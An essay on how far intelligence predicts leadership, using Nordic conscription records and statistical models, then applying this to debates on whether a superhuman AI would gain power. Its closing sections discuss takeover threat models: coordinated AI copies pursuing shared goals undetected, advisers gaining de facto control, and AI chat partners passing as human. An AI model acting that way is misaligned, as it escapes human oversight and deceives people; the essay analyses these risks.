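Sweden used to test nearly all men for military service at about 18. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to records of who later held office. Psychologists had also interviewed the conscripts who scored average or better on the intelligence test, and rated their potential as military leaders. The table shows how far several groups were above the average in 2011, in standard deviations:

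| Group | Intelligence | Equivalent IQ | Leadership rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | .58 | 109 | .65 |
| Members of parliament | .68 | 110 | .76 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | .84 | 113 | .88 |
| Academic economists | 1.00 | 115 | .35 |
| Doctors | 1.21 | 118 | .71 |

When Dal Bó and colleagues pooled six elections from 1991 to 2010, the figures for intelligence were slightly higher, at .68 for mayors and .84 for members of parliament. By either set of figures, these leaders were more intelligent than the average man but less intelligent than the average doctor. Doctors and economists must pass many more exams, and they don't have to win over voters or a board.

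Average intelligence rose with each step up in politics. In the pooled data, men who ran for a local council and lost scored .26 standard deviations above the mean, and those who won scored .47 above. Mayors and members of parliament scored higher still. Repeated selection therefore seems to favour ability, but how much this implies about the few people at the very top depends on how narrow the selection is.

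Family privilege is unlikely to explain most of this pattern, because the intelligence gap between elected politicians and their siblings was 70 percent as large as the gap between the politicians and the population. Local councillors' fathers also came almost evenly from all parts of the Swedish income distribution.

The evidence from business is more mixed. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied about 26,000 Swedish chief executives using the same kind of military records. Chief executives of family firms run by the founder or an heir scored about half a standard deviation lower on intelligence than those of companies not owned by a family. Some of that gap may arise because family firms tend to be smaller, but a firm that chooses only among relatives also has few candidates.

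### Does extraversion keep its lead?

Personality seems to matter more than intelligence among the Swedish chief executives. In companies with assets above about 1.3 billion dollars, the median chief executive had scored higher than 83 percent of the population on intelligence, but higher than 92 percent on a psychologist's rating of personality. If scores follow a bell curve, these are about .95 and 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. When Adams and colleagues used both measures, along with height, to predict who would run a company of any size, an extra standard deviation on the personality rating had almost twice the effect of one on intelligence.

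However, this rating covers much more than extraversion. Conscripts earned a high mark for being outgoing, but also for persistence, emotional stability, independence, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. The Big Five combined would be a fairer comparison from the small-group research, and they also predict leadership much better than intelligence does.

The psychologists could also see the conscripts' test results before rating them, so the rating may partly reflect intelligence. It is also closer to an observer's impression than to a questionnaire, because it records how a young man came across in an interview, and the qualities that impressed the psychologist when he was 18 may well impress a board when he is 45.

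Finnish data allow a better comparison because they separate the traits. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2025) uses tests that the Finnish military gives to all conscripts, about 80 percent of men. The personality test includes a measure of leadership motivation, the wish to take charge of groups and influence others, which is very close to dominance. The table shows how far each group is from the average man, in standard deviations. The figures for members of parliament and managers are approximate because they were converted from raw scores using the spread implied by the published averages.

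| Trait at about 18 | Local councillors | Members of parliament | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership motivation | .44 | 1.13 | .60 |
| Sociability | .31 | .82 | .43 |
| Dutifulness | .41 | .93 | .40 |
| Verbal reasoning | .35 | .74 | .56 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | .33 | .67 | .59 |
| Visuospatial reasoning | .12 | .25 | .35 |

Members of parliament differed from other men most in their wish to lead. They took the test as conscripts, long before they held office, so their careers cannot have produced this wish, whereas working managers' jobs may shape how they describe themselves. The researchers also compared local politicians with other conscripts on a scale designed to detect flattering answers, and the politicians' scores were not much higher.

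Sociability had no such lead. It was slightly above verbal reasoning among members of parliament and slightly below it among local councillors. Among managers, it was clearly below both verbal and arithmetic reasoning. The Dunedin study likewise linked management jobs to forcefulness but not to sociability. Whether extraversion still predicts leadership better than intelligence does outside the laboratory therefore depends on which part of extraversion one measures.

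### Wanting office and winning it

Leadership motivation mattered mostly because it made people more likely to run for office. Finnish parties accept most people who want to run for a local council and almost always list their candidates alphabetically. Each voter picks one person. Jokela and colleagues found that, with the other traits held constant, an extra standard deviation of leadership motivation raised the chance of running by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, a large effect given that fewer than 2 percent of eligible people run. An extra standard deviation of arithmetic reasoning raised it by less than 0.2 points.

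The ranking of traits changed once people were on the ballot. Winners and losers differed most, by .20 standard deviations, in activity-energy, a trait related to extraversion that involves liking fast, vigorous work. Winners also scored .17 higher on arithmetic reasoning and .14 higher on verbal reasoning, but only .10 higher on leadership motivation and .09 higher on sociability. With the other traits held constant, leadership motivation gave candidates no clear advantage and may have hurt them slightly.

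The election is the stage of this process most like emergence, since other people do the choosing. Finnish voters favoured intelligence at least as much as sociability, perhaps because they often know the candidates. In a 2017 survey, about half said they personally knew the candidate they had voted for, and fewer than a tenth had learnt about that candidate through the campaign. Candidates with higher ability may also have had better jobs and education, which voters can see without judging anyone's intelligence.

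Voters elsewhere also say they care less about extraversion than the small-group results might suggest. *What personality traits do citizens want politicians to have?* (2025) combined an observational study with two experiments in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In the larger experiment, 4,313 people chose between invented candidates whose characteristics varied. People valued conscientiousness more than extraversion, and personality mattered more than candidates' other characteristics. But participants couldn't meet the candidates, so the method may miss much of what extraverts gain from meeting voters.

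Boards of directors might be more susceptible to that charm. Chief Executive's *Identifying the CEO Genome* reports research in which extraverts were more likely to impress in job interviews but achieved no better results once appointed. The source is a trade magazine. The research also covers people who were already serious candidates for chief executive, so it can't show how much extraversion helps someone become a candidate. Still, the finding fits the pattern in small groups, where extraversion is more closely linked to emerging as a leader than to leading effectively.

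Personality questionnaires filled in by serving politicians are less useful, because politicians have obvious reasons to claim to be agreeable. *Personalities of politicians and voters* found that 103 Italian politicians scored higher than the public on agreeableness and on energy, which is similar to extraversion, but they also scored higher on a measure of giving socially desirable answers. The Finnish tests do not measure agreeableness well either, so it remains unclear whether agreeable people have as little advantage in politics as they do in small groups.

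### What carries over and what is untested

Intelligence gives a limited advantage both in small groups and in the careers that these studies cover. *From classroom to conscription. Leadership emergence in childhood and early adulthood* followed a single cohort and found that cognitive ability helped predict both which pupils their class nominated to organise a party in the sixth grade and which of them the military later judged suitable as officers. Social class mattered at both stages. If the military assessors used intelligence scores, as the Swedish and Finnish militaries do, the second result arises partly because intelligence was one of the selection criteria.

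The wish to take charge predicts leadership in companies and governments as well as in small groups. Conscientiousness probably does too, since dutifulness set the Finnish politicians apart about as clearly as any other trait. So does height. The median chief executive of a large Swedish company was taller than 74 percent of the population, and height helped predict who became a chief executive even after Adams and colleagues accounted for intelligence and personality. This makes it less likely that only strangers making quick judgments respond to features with little bearing on competence, although tall people may also have grown up healthier.

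The most striking laboratory results have had no comparable test in companies or governments, because these records don't show how intelligent people seemed to their colleagues or how much they talked in meetings. The correlation of .60 between perceived intelligence and emergence as a leader could be much lower in a company where everyone knows the sales figures, or just as high if the people who make appointments rely on impressions. To find out, researchers could record how trainees speak and how clever they seem in their first weeks at a firm, then see who runs it twenty years later.

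It is also uncertain how far the Nordic results apply elsewhere. The military tests cover only men, and the women who reached high office may have needed more ability, or different traits, to overcome bias. Money hardly matters in these local elections. The median Finnish candidate in 2017 spent less than 200 euros, and most Swedish candidates who campaigned for personal votes spent under 600 dollars. Where campaigns cost millions, wealth and fundraising skill could outweigh intelligence and sociability. None of these data include dictators or coup leaders, who are selected in a different way.

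## What a modest correlation predicts about the most powerful people

The chief executives of large Swedish companies scored .84 standard deviations above the average man on the military's intelligence test, equivalent to an IQ of 113. One might expect a much higher score if intelligence helps people rise. A short calculation shows what score to expect if intelligence is modestly correlated with leadership.

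### The model

Suppose everybody has one score for intelligence and another for attained leadership, meaning how high a leading position they reach. Both scores follow a bell curve, and they correlate at r. People who are z standard deviations above average on leadership will then have this average intelligence, also in standard deviations:

average intelligence = r × z

Plant breeders use the same rule to predict how much each trait will improve when they select plants on an overall score (Beavis, Lamkey and colleagues, *Multiple Trait Selection*).

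The corrected correlation between intelligence test scores and leader emergence is .25. That figure comes mostly from small groups, so applying it to whole careers is an assumption, but the British studies of management jobs found a similar relationship. If, for illustration, 1 person in 2,000 holds a certain kind of post, and leadership attainment follows a bell curve, the holders are at least 3.29 standard deviations above the mean in attainment. Someone at that cutoff would be expected to score .25 times 3.29, or .82, standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. That is an IQ of about 112, very close to the figure for the Swedish chief executives.

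Strictly, .82 is the average for people exactly at the cut-off. Those above it have higher leadership scores, so the whole group averages 3.55 on leadership and .89 on intelligence, an IQ of 113.

The rarity of the post makes little difference. For a position that only 1 person in a million reaches, z is 4.75 and the predicted average is 1.19 standard deviations above the mean, an IQ of 118. Making the post 500 times rarer adds less than 6 IQ points. The choice of r matters about as much. As r increases from .20 to .30, the defensible range, the predicted IQ rises from 110 to 115 for the 1-in-2,000 post and from 114 to 121 for the 1-in-a-million post.

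Leaders at z = 3.29 would average an IQ of 145, three standard deviations above the mean, only if r were about .91. Even two mental tests, the American military's entrance test and a college admissions test, correlate at only .767, so intelligence would have to predict who runs a company better than scores on one of these tests predict scores on the other.

The model can also explain why Swedish doctors, at 1.21, scored higher than the chief executives. If 1 man in 100 became a doctor, and these men were the top 1 percent on whatever medical schools select for, they would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on it. A correlation of about .45 between that quality and intelligence would then produce their score of 1.21. Doctors can be more intelligent on average than chief executives, even though medicine is less exclusive, because admission to medicine depends more on the abilities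 that intelligence tests measure.

### Why the extremes rarely coincide

The rule works in the other direction too. Somebody 3.29 standard deviations above average on intelligence will, on average, be only .82 above average on leadership. The table shows how often the same person is at the top on both when r is .25:

| Top group on intelligence | Chance of being in the same top group on leadership | Compared with a random person |
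|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 19% | 1.9 times as likely |
| Top 1% | 4.4% | 4.4 times as likely |
| Top 0.1% | 1.0% | 10 times as likely |
| Top 0.01% | 0.25% | 25 times as likely |

A person in the top 0.1 percent on intelligence is ten times as likely as a random person to be in the top 0.1 percent on leadership, but the chance is still only 1 percent. As the cutoff for both groups gets stricter, a smaller share of the most intelligent people are also among the top leaders, even though their advantage over a random person grows. Looking only at that share therefore understates how much intelligence matters at the top.

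*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) gives an intuitive explanation for the lack of overlap. In a simple example, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are uncorrelated. For every 10 people more than four standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 430 are more than three above. The 10 will mostly be ordinary in conscientiousness, because so small a group is unlikely to include anyone exceptional on a second trait. Among the 430, about 10 will be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. Someone at +3 and +2 has a total of 5, and so will be richer than someone at +4 and 0. The richest people will therefore usually be very intelligent but not the most intelligent, even though more intelligence always helps in this example.

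The same arithmetic applies to leaders. In a population of a million, 500 people would hold the posts that 1 in 2,000 people hold. With r at .25, the model predicts that they would come from these groups:

| IQ | People | Leaders | Chance of being a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 500,000 | 90 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 100–115 | 341,000 | 183 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 115–130 | 136,000 | 164 | 1 in 830 |
| 130–145 | 21,400 | 56 | 1 in 380 |
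| Above 145 | 1,350 | 7 | 1 in 180 |

Each step up in IQ bracket at least doubles a person's chance of becoming a leader, except the step to the highest bracket, which nearly doubles it. But there are about 250 times as many people between 100 and 115 as above 145, so the lower bracket supplies far more of the leaders. Of the 500 leaders, 7 would have an IQ above 145 and 90 would have a below-average IQ.

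The lack of overlap at the extremes is a general property of bell curves. *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (Sibuya, 1960) showed that as the cut-off on both traits rises, the chance that someone above it on one trait is also above it on the other falls towards zero for any correlation below 1. Mathematicians call this asymptotic independence, which Balkema and Nolde describe as well known in *Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities*.

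In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, Gwern simulated how often the person who ranks first on one trait also ranks first on another. With a correlation of .25, this happened 18 percent of the time among 10 people and 11 percent of the time among 20. These rates are 1.8 and 2.2 times the chance of a random pick, so the advantage over picking at random was larger in the larger group. Gwern concludes the opposite, that the benefit of the correlation fades as groups grow until the chance is no better than random.

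Gwern is right, though, that a trait can matter a great deal even when the person who ranks first on it doesn't rank first on the outcome. For the most intelligent of 100 people to have just a 50% chance of being the top leader, the correlation between intelligence and leadership would have to be about .91.

### Selecting on several qualities at once

A correlation below 1 means that other things also affect who leads, such as extraversion, ambition, family connections and luck. The more of them there are, the less a selector can demand of any one. Suppose leadership is the sum of several unrelated qualities that all matter equally, and the top 1 person in 2,000 on the total becomes a leader:

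| Number of qualities | Correlation of each with leadership | Leaders' average on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.55 |
| 2 | .71 | 2.51 |
| 5 | .45 | 1.59 |
| 16 | .25 | .89 |

Intelligence would thus have a correlation of .25 if it were one of sixteen equally important influences. The leaders in the last row are selected as strictly as those in the first, but they average only .89 standard deviations above the mean on each quality, and they stand out because they are somewhat above average on nearly all of them.

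Breeders face the same problem when they want a crop with high yield, short stems and resistance to disease. They can combine the traits into an index, as above, or set a minimum for each and discard every plant that falls short. Minimums reduce the average further. Selecting 1 candidate in 2,000 with equal minimums on five unrelated traits would require setting each minimum so that 22 percent of people pass it. Those who pass all five would average 1.35 on each trait, compared with 1.59 under the index. Minimums exclude a brilliant person who narrowly misses one of them, whereas the index would let brilliance compensate.

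Selection on several qualities also distorts what people learn by studying leaders alone. In the second row of the table, intelligence and another quality, such as charm, matter equally and are unrelated in the population. Among the chosen leaders, the two would correlate at about −.88, because a leader with relatively little charm would have needed to be very intelligent to be chosen. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. An observer who met only leaders might wrongly conclude that intelligence makes people charmless, or that it is a handicap for charming people.

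### Whether leaders' scores could reveal a limit

In the model, each additional IQ point helps as much as the last, yet the predicted average IQ of leaders is still only about 113. Leaders' moderate scores alone therefore do not show, as some people think, that intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point.

They also don't show that it continues. If intelligence helped just as much up to an IQ of 120 but not at all beyond it, the top 1 in 2,000 on leadership would have an average IQ of about 111. That is less than 3 points lower than if the benefit had no limit, and a small change in the assumed correlation or in the rarity of the post could produce the same difference. Few people have an IQ above 120, so whether extra intelligence helps them barely affects the average.

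A better test is to count how many people with very high scores become leaders. If the benefit of a higher IQ continued at the same rate above 120, a person with an IQ of 145 would be nearly four times as likely to reach the 1-in-2,000 post as a person with an IQ of 120. If the benefit stopped at 120, their chances would be equal.

Such a test requires an intelligence measure that can tell very able people apart. The Swedish and Finnish militaries both summarise results on a nine-point scale whose highest category starts at about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so men with IQs of 130 and 150 get the same score. The Finnish records also contain the underlying marks, which are more precise, but each part of the test has only 40 questions, so the most able men may all get nearly everything right.

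### Is the relationship a straight line?

The model assumes that average leadership rises in a straight line with intelligence. This may not hold above an IQ of about 120, where Antonakis and colleagues found that coworkers rated mid-level leaders lower as IQ rose, though the people rated were already leaders.

Large data sets on earnings provide an indirect test, since pay usually rises with responsibility. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that average ability levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean among the best-paid men in Sweden. The top 1 percent scored slightly below those just under them. The University of Amsterdam (2023) quotes an explanation that attributes this to luck and the social environment a person is born into.

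Terviö (2023), however, concludes from Finnish data in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* that the relationship between test scores and earnings becomes steeper near the top. Among men ranked by their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45, those at the 80th percentile had an average test score around the 60th percentile. The average score was at the 68th percentile for men at the 90th percentile of earnings, and at the 80th for those in the top 1 percent.

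Most of this steepening comes from measuring in percentiles. The 80th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve are less than half a standard deviation apart, while the 90th percentile and the middle of the top 1 percent are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. Among better-paid Finns, a straight-line model with a correlation of .44 predicts average test scores at the 61st, 66th and 81st percentiles, almost exactly what Terviö found. The model fits poorly for the lowest-paid 40 percent, whose scores hardly vary with earnings, but few of them are likely to run companies.

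Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later found nearly the same pattern in Finland and Norway, using records on more than 350,000 men in each country. Their abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that the countries may separate wages from capital income differently, which would matter most for the rich, or that future top earners in Sweden may have made less effort on the test. The Swedish plateau is in pay, while Swedish politicians' scores rose with each step from defeated council candidates to members of parliament.

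### Minimum requirements

Intelligence might matter only up to some minimum, for example because a board won't consider anyone without a degree. Suppose that nobody of below-average intelligence could hold a leading post, and that above the average, intelligence made no difference. Leaders would then average .80 standard deviations above the mean, almost the same as the .82 from the steady-benefit model. This is another reason not to infer from leaders' average intelligence how intelligence affects who becomes a leader.

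The two possibilities differ in how much leaders' scores vary. In the steady-benefit model, leaders vary almost as much as everyone else, and nearly a fifth of them are below average. With a strict minimum, no leaders are below average, and their scores bunch together just above the minimum. The Finnish and Norwegian earnings data fall between the two. Very low scores are almost absent among the top earners, and in Finland the middle half of men in the top 1 percent spans about 0.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.5 in the lower half of earners. The steady-benefit model predicts about 1.2 for the top 1 percent. Minimum requirements therefore probably matter somewhat, although a test that is too easy for the ablest men would also squeeze the top earners' scores together.

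### When qualities multiply

Perhaps the qualities that make a leader multiply instead of adding up, so that a serious weakness in one cancels strengths in the others. Suppose intelligence and charm are each scored in standard deviations above a minimum, which is set at two below average. Someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence and average in charm scores 5 and 2, while someone 1.5 above average in both scores 3.5 on each. Both people's scores add up to 7, but the products are 10 and 12.25, so the all-rounder comes out ahead if the qualities multiply.

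Multiplying the qualities thus favours balanced people and makes leaders slightly less extreme on each one than adding them does. The difference is often small. Beavis and colleagues report that breeders can approximate a multiplied score by adding the traits, with equal weight per standard deviation. Their evidence comes from crops, and the approximation could fail for leaders if a single weakness, such as a criminal conviction, rules someone out.

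### Extremes that occur together

Bell curves are a convenient assumption that is hard to check at the extremes. Power surely doesn't follow one, since a president may have thousands of times as much as a mayor. This isn't a problem because the model uses only people's ranks, which can be placed on a bell curve however large the gaps in power are.

A more serious problem would arise if intelligence and leadership were linked differently at the extremes than in the middle. A reader of *Why the tails come apart* gives the example of financial markets, where prices in different sectors move fairly independently in ordinary times but fall together in a crisis. Something similar could happen with leadership if, for instance, elite universities found the most gifted students and introduced them to powerful people. The most intelligent people and the top leaders would then overlap more than the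 model predicts. If gifted students instead went into mathematics or medicine, the overlap would be smaller. The overall correlation could be .25 in both cases, because so few people are at the extremes.

### Contests with one winner, and luck

Many leading positions go to one person, so a candidate who is very slightly better than the runner-up may gain all the power of the office. A moderate difference in intelligence between leaders and other people is therefore compatible with an enormous difference in power. Having only one winner doesn't change the average intelligence predicted for leaders, provided that the winner is the person highest on leadership.

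Large contests also favour people whose results vary a lot. *Leading the Field* (Evans, Rivest and Stark, 2014) starts from the observation that the schools with the best average results are often small, because a few pupils can push a small school's average far up or down. It shows that contestants who are evenly matched in pairs can have unequal chances of winning in a large field. Under suitable assumptions, the most variable contestant has the best chance. According to Cook's *Variance matters more than mean in the extremes*, a sufficiently extreme result is more likely to have come from the wider of two bell curves.

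For leaders, the wider curve might describe people who found companies or join revolutions, and the narrower one people who rise through a civil service. Suppose both groups do equally well on average, but results have a standard deviation of 1.5 in the risky careers and 1 in the safe ones. About 1 person in 260 in a risky career would get beyond +4, compared with 1 in 32,000 in a safe one. If the people in safe careers were also two standard deviations more intelligent, and each standard deviation raised their expected result by .25, their chance would improve to 1 in 4,300. People in risky careers would still be about 16 times as likely to get beyond +4.

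Luck of this kind lowers the average intelligence of the people at the very top, because most of them got there by taking a gamble that paid off. But intelligence still helps. In this example, being more intelligent makes a person in a safe career about seven times as likely to get beyond +4, and it would help a gambler too.

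## Does the evidence count against the claim that intelligence confers power?

Few of the most powerful people are exceptionally intelligent, and several writers have concluded that a superhuman AI need not become powerful either. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. If intelligence conferred power, the most intelligent people would hold most of it.
2. They mostly do not.
3. So intelligence does not confer much power.
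4. So an AI could become far more intelligent than any person without becoming powerful.

The last step matters most because many people who fear that AI will take control from humanity assume that superior intelligence would be enough.

### Three versions of the argument

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, grants that intelligence helps people gain power but doubts that it matters more than money, allies, social standing and trust. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elected representatives are only slightly smarter than average, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. Grace still considers the risk that AI will destroy humanity a reasonable concern, but sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly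 likely.

She also notices that writers, actors and comedians, who display their intelligence, become rich and famous more often than scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions. This fits the finding that perceived intelligence predicts leadership in small groups far better than intelligence test scores do. But she admits that entertainment may simply be a field in which a few people get nearly all the money and fame.

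In the same year, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a more specific case in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They argue that AI's main advantage over people would be processing large amounts of information quickly, which IQ scores roughly measure in humans. If that ability were the key to running a company or a country, they reason, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers. Leaders in the Swedish military data do not come from that group, and doctors, lawyers and economists score higher than chief executives and politicians.

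Barak and Edelman attribute this to how far ahead each job requires people to plan. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it. A company's strategy for the next decade depends on so many unpredictable people and events that extra analysis soon stops helping, just as complex weather models lose their advantage over simple ones in longer-range forecasts. They therefore expect AI to be a much better engineer than chief executive, and think people with good AI tools could compete with an AI that makes long-term plans.

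Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, emphasises authority and trust, arguing that an American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, not because of an unusual talent for planning. Patel points out that physicists do not run the world, and suggests that extreme power might correlate even less with abstract reasoning than with height. The evidence does not support this suggestion. Height and intelligence predict who becomes the leader of a small group about equally well, and the median chief executive of a large Swedish company ranked higher among his countrymen in intelligence than in height.

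### Should the most intelligent people be in charge?

If "intelligence confers power" means only that intelligence improves a person's chances of gaining power, rather than guaranteeing it, the most intelligent people need not hold most of the power. At a correlation of .25, the holders of a post that 1 person in 2,000 reaches would have an average IQ of about 113, even though every additional IQ point improves a person's chances of reaching it.

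Barak and Edelman's test is too strict, because a trait could matter more than all others combined and still fail it. For the holders of such a post to average three standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, the correlation between intelligence and leadership would have to be about .84, which means intelligence would account for about 70 percent of the variance in who leads.

In the Swedish figures they cite, chief executives' intelligence also rises with company size. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored about .4 standard deviations above the average man, compared with .6 for firms with 25 to 249 employees and .85 for larger ones. If intelligence stopped helping as plans involved more people, we would not expect the largest firms to have the most intelligent chief executives. However, large firms may also attract more applicants or care more about degrees.

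Perhaps companies would do better with more intelligent leaders than the ones they choose. Barak and Edelman find this implausible because companies that pay chief executives so much have strong reason to look for the best. But a board can pay only for qualities it recognises, and groups often misjudge ability.

An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning leaders at random. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) did this repeatedly in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* and measured how much each leader improved a team's performance. Successful leaders scored higher on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), social intelligence and decision-making skill. Intelligence may therefore help people lead well even if it does much less to help them become leaders.

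Most of the people with the highest test scores do not hold power, so a high score is not enough, and other advantages often outweigh it. This does not show that intelligence confers little power, since a moderate effect would produce much the same set of leaders.

### The narrow and the broad sense of intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, think this kind of evidence is irrelevant to whether intelligence confers power. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the book's website, they agree that nerds do not run the world. But they use "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice. That includes an engineer's ability to send people to the moon and also an orator's ability to move a crowd, because charisma too comes from the brain.

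In this broad sense, intelligence includes some of the traits that compete with IQ as predictors of leadership. Reading a social situation and adapting to it is a mental skill, and so is working out what a group expects of its leader. A low correlation between IQ and leadership is then weak evidence about whether intelligence brings power. But the wish to take charge, which set Finnish members of parliament apart more than any other measured trait, is a motive rather than an ability, and somebody could have it without being good at anything.

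Patel objects that if intelligence is defined so broadly that it just means power, the claim that intelligence brings power is trivially true, and nobody can learn anything about AI from it. He once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and someone asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel says the same definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

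This objection succeeds only if a person's resources count as part of their intelligence. Stalin could achieve his goals partly because he had an army and a secret police. To judge his ability, one would have to ask how well others would have done from the same starting position. An heir to a throne may have great power and little ability of any kind, so power and ability can differ. The broad claim is therefore meaningful, but testing it requires measuring ability separately from power. Weidmann and colleagues measured social intelligence separately from leaders' effect on their teams, but nobody has done anything similar for the full range of abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

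Patel also argues that AI companies are building something narrower, because they train their systems on economically valuable tasks such as coding. Skill at these tasks does not correlate strongly with power. He concedes that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has, so the disagreement is only about what training produces. Barak and Edelman are more doubtful that intelligence helps much with manipulating people. They point out that an adult who tries to talk a child out of a toy gains little from being cleverer. But adults generally do control what children do, through planning as well as strength and legal authority.

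### Do people differ too little for intelligence to show its effect?

Another objection is that people are too similar in intelligence for its effect to show. If all humans have roughly the same mental abilities, differences in wealth, looks and luck could decide who leads. Similarly, height would hardly predict who scores most on a basketball team whose players are within an inch of each other.

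The formula for range restriction shows how large this effect could be. If the standard deviation of intelligence were ten times as large, each point had the same effect as now, and everything else stayed the same, a correlation of .25 between intelligence and leadership would become about .93. Intelligence now accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in leadership. With ten times the spread, its contribution would grow a hundredfold while the rest did not change, so its share would rise to about 87 percent. The more intelligent of two people would rank higher on leadership 88 percent of the time, instead of 58 percent.

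This calculation is not evidence that a superhuman AI would gain power, because its result follows from its assumptions. Height correlates with leader emergence at .24, so the same calculation also gives .93 for height. If the heights of young American men varied ten times as much, about 1 in 740 would be almost 13 feet tall or taller, and 1 in 160 would have a height below zero. Nobody would conclude from the .93 that a 13-foot candidate was almost certain to win an election.

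The assumptions are just as doubtful for intelligence. No study has observed people nearly that far outside the human range, and in Simonton's models a person wins over fewer additional people with each step up in intelligence. An IQ score also describes a person's standing relative to other people, so it is unclear what a tenfold spread would mean. Finally, the calculation holds legal rights, property and the trust people place in someone constant, but an AI would differ from a person in all three.

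Grace disputes the claim that people are nearly identical. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, where a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. She roughly estimates that an amateur is 400 to 2,800 points above a program that moves at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't reach world-champion level until 1997. If the human range were tiny, they should have crossed it much faster.

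This reply works well for chess skill but less well for general intelligence. The worst chess players have hardly practised, so part of the gap between them and the best players reflects training. Computers are also so far beyond the best human players that, as Barak and Edelman say, no meaningful competition between them is possible. A wide human range can therefore leave plenty of room above it. We can't tell from the tenfold calculation or the chess ratings how much a general ability far above the human range would matter in politics or business.

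### One mind or many

Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains humanity's power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob benefits from discoveries that millions of other people made and shared. By this reasoning, an AI slightly more intelligent than any one person could not match the achievements of a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century.

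Patel makes a similar argument about nations. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who wrote that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers, since people in more intelligent societies cooperate and save more. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

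The stronger national correlation is weak evidence for spillovers, because averaging removes much of the luck in individual lives. Suppose people live in groups of 100 whose average IQs have a standard deviation of 5 points. If intelligence and success correlate at .25 among individuals, the group averages would correlate at about .65 even if nobody benefited from anyone else's intelligence. Rich countries can also afford better schools and health care, which may raise test scores.

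Even so, the distinction between individuals and groups matters for AI, because one model can run as many copies at once. A comment on Patel's essay argues that thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue shared goals in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. Large groups of agents can already achieve a great deal. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng et al., 2026) mentions that about ten thousand OpenAI agents working in parallel proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become infinite in a finite time.

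The correlation of .25 describes whom people follow, so it has little bearing on what thousands of cooperating copies could do. Copies that already work together do not need to impress one another, so a talkative rival or a misunderstood explanation matters less. Their power depends on what the group can do and what other people let it do.

Grace and Patel both accept much of this. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. She thinks systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by normal commercial means. Both accept that AI could become powerful but doubt that a single mind would outthink everybody.

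### Power that people grant

An AI system could be extremely capable and still have no authority. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing as examples. They helped the Allies win the Second World War, but none of them gained significant political power. Only governments could enrich uranium or intercept enemy messages on the necessary scale, so the scientists' work made existing leaders stronger.

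AI systems may be in a similar position. Grace notes that people could deny them property, votes and wages, and that employers have reason to distrust a system whose values they cannot check. So the modest conclusion that an intelligent AI need not be powerful is surely right, since an AI that controlled nothing and that nobody listened to would have no power, however intelligent it was.

But people can hand over power without giving anyone a title. Barak and Edelman distinguish an AI adviser, which explains its recommendations to a human who decides, from an AI chief executive, whose strategy people would have to follow blindly. They doubt that a sensible board would accept an AI chief executive. But an AI adviser could end up with much the same power. A human chief executive who approves every recommendation, because checking takes time and earlier advice was good, has handed the decisions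 to the adviser. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly warned against handing over control in November 2026, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei denied favouring it.

Distrust may also be a weaker barrier than it seems, at least when people do not know they are dealing with an AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work in groups of three by text chat. Some groups had one or two AI members, which the researchers did not disclose. One task was a survival ranking, similar to the shipwreck exercise in studies of leader emergence. People identified AI teammates as AI 32 percent of the time and misidentified human teammates as AI 28 percent of the time, so they did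 no better than chance.

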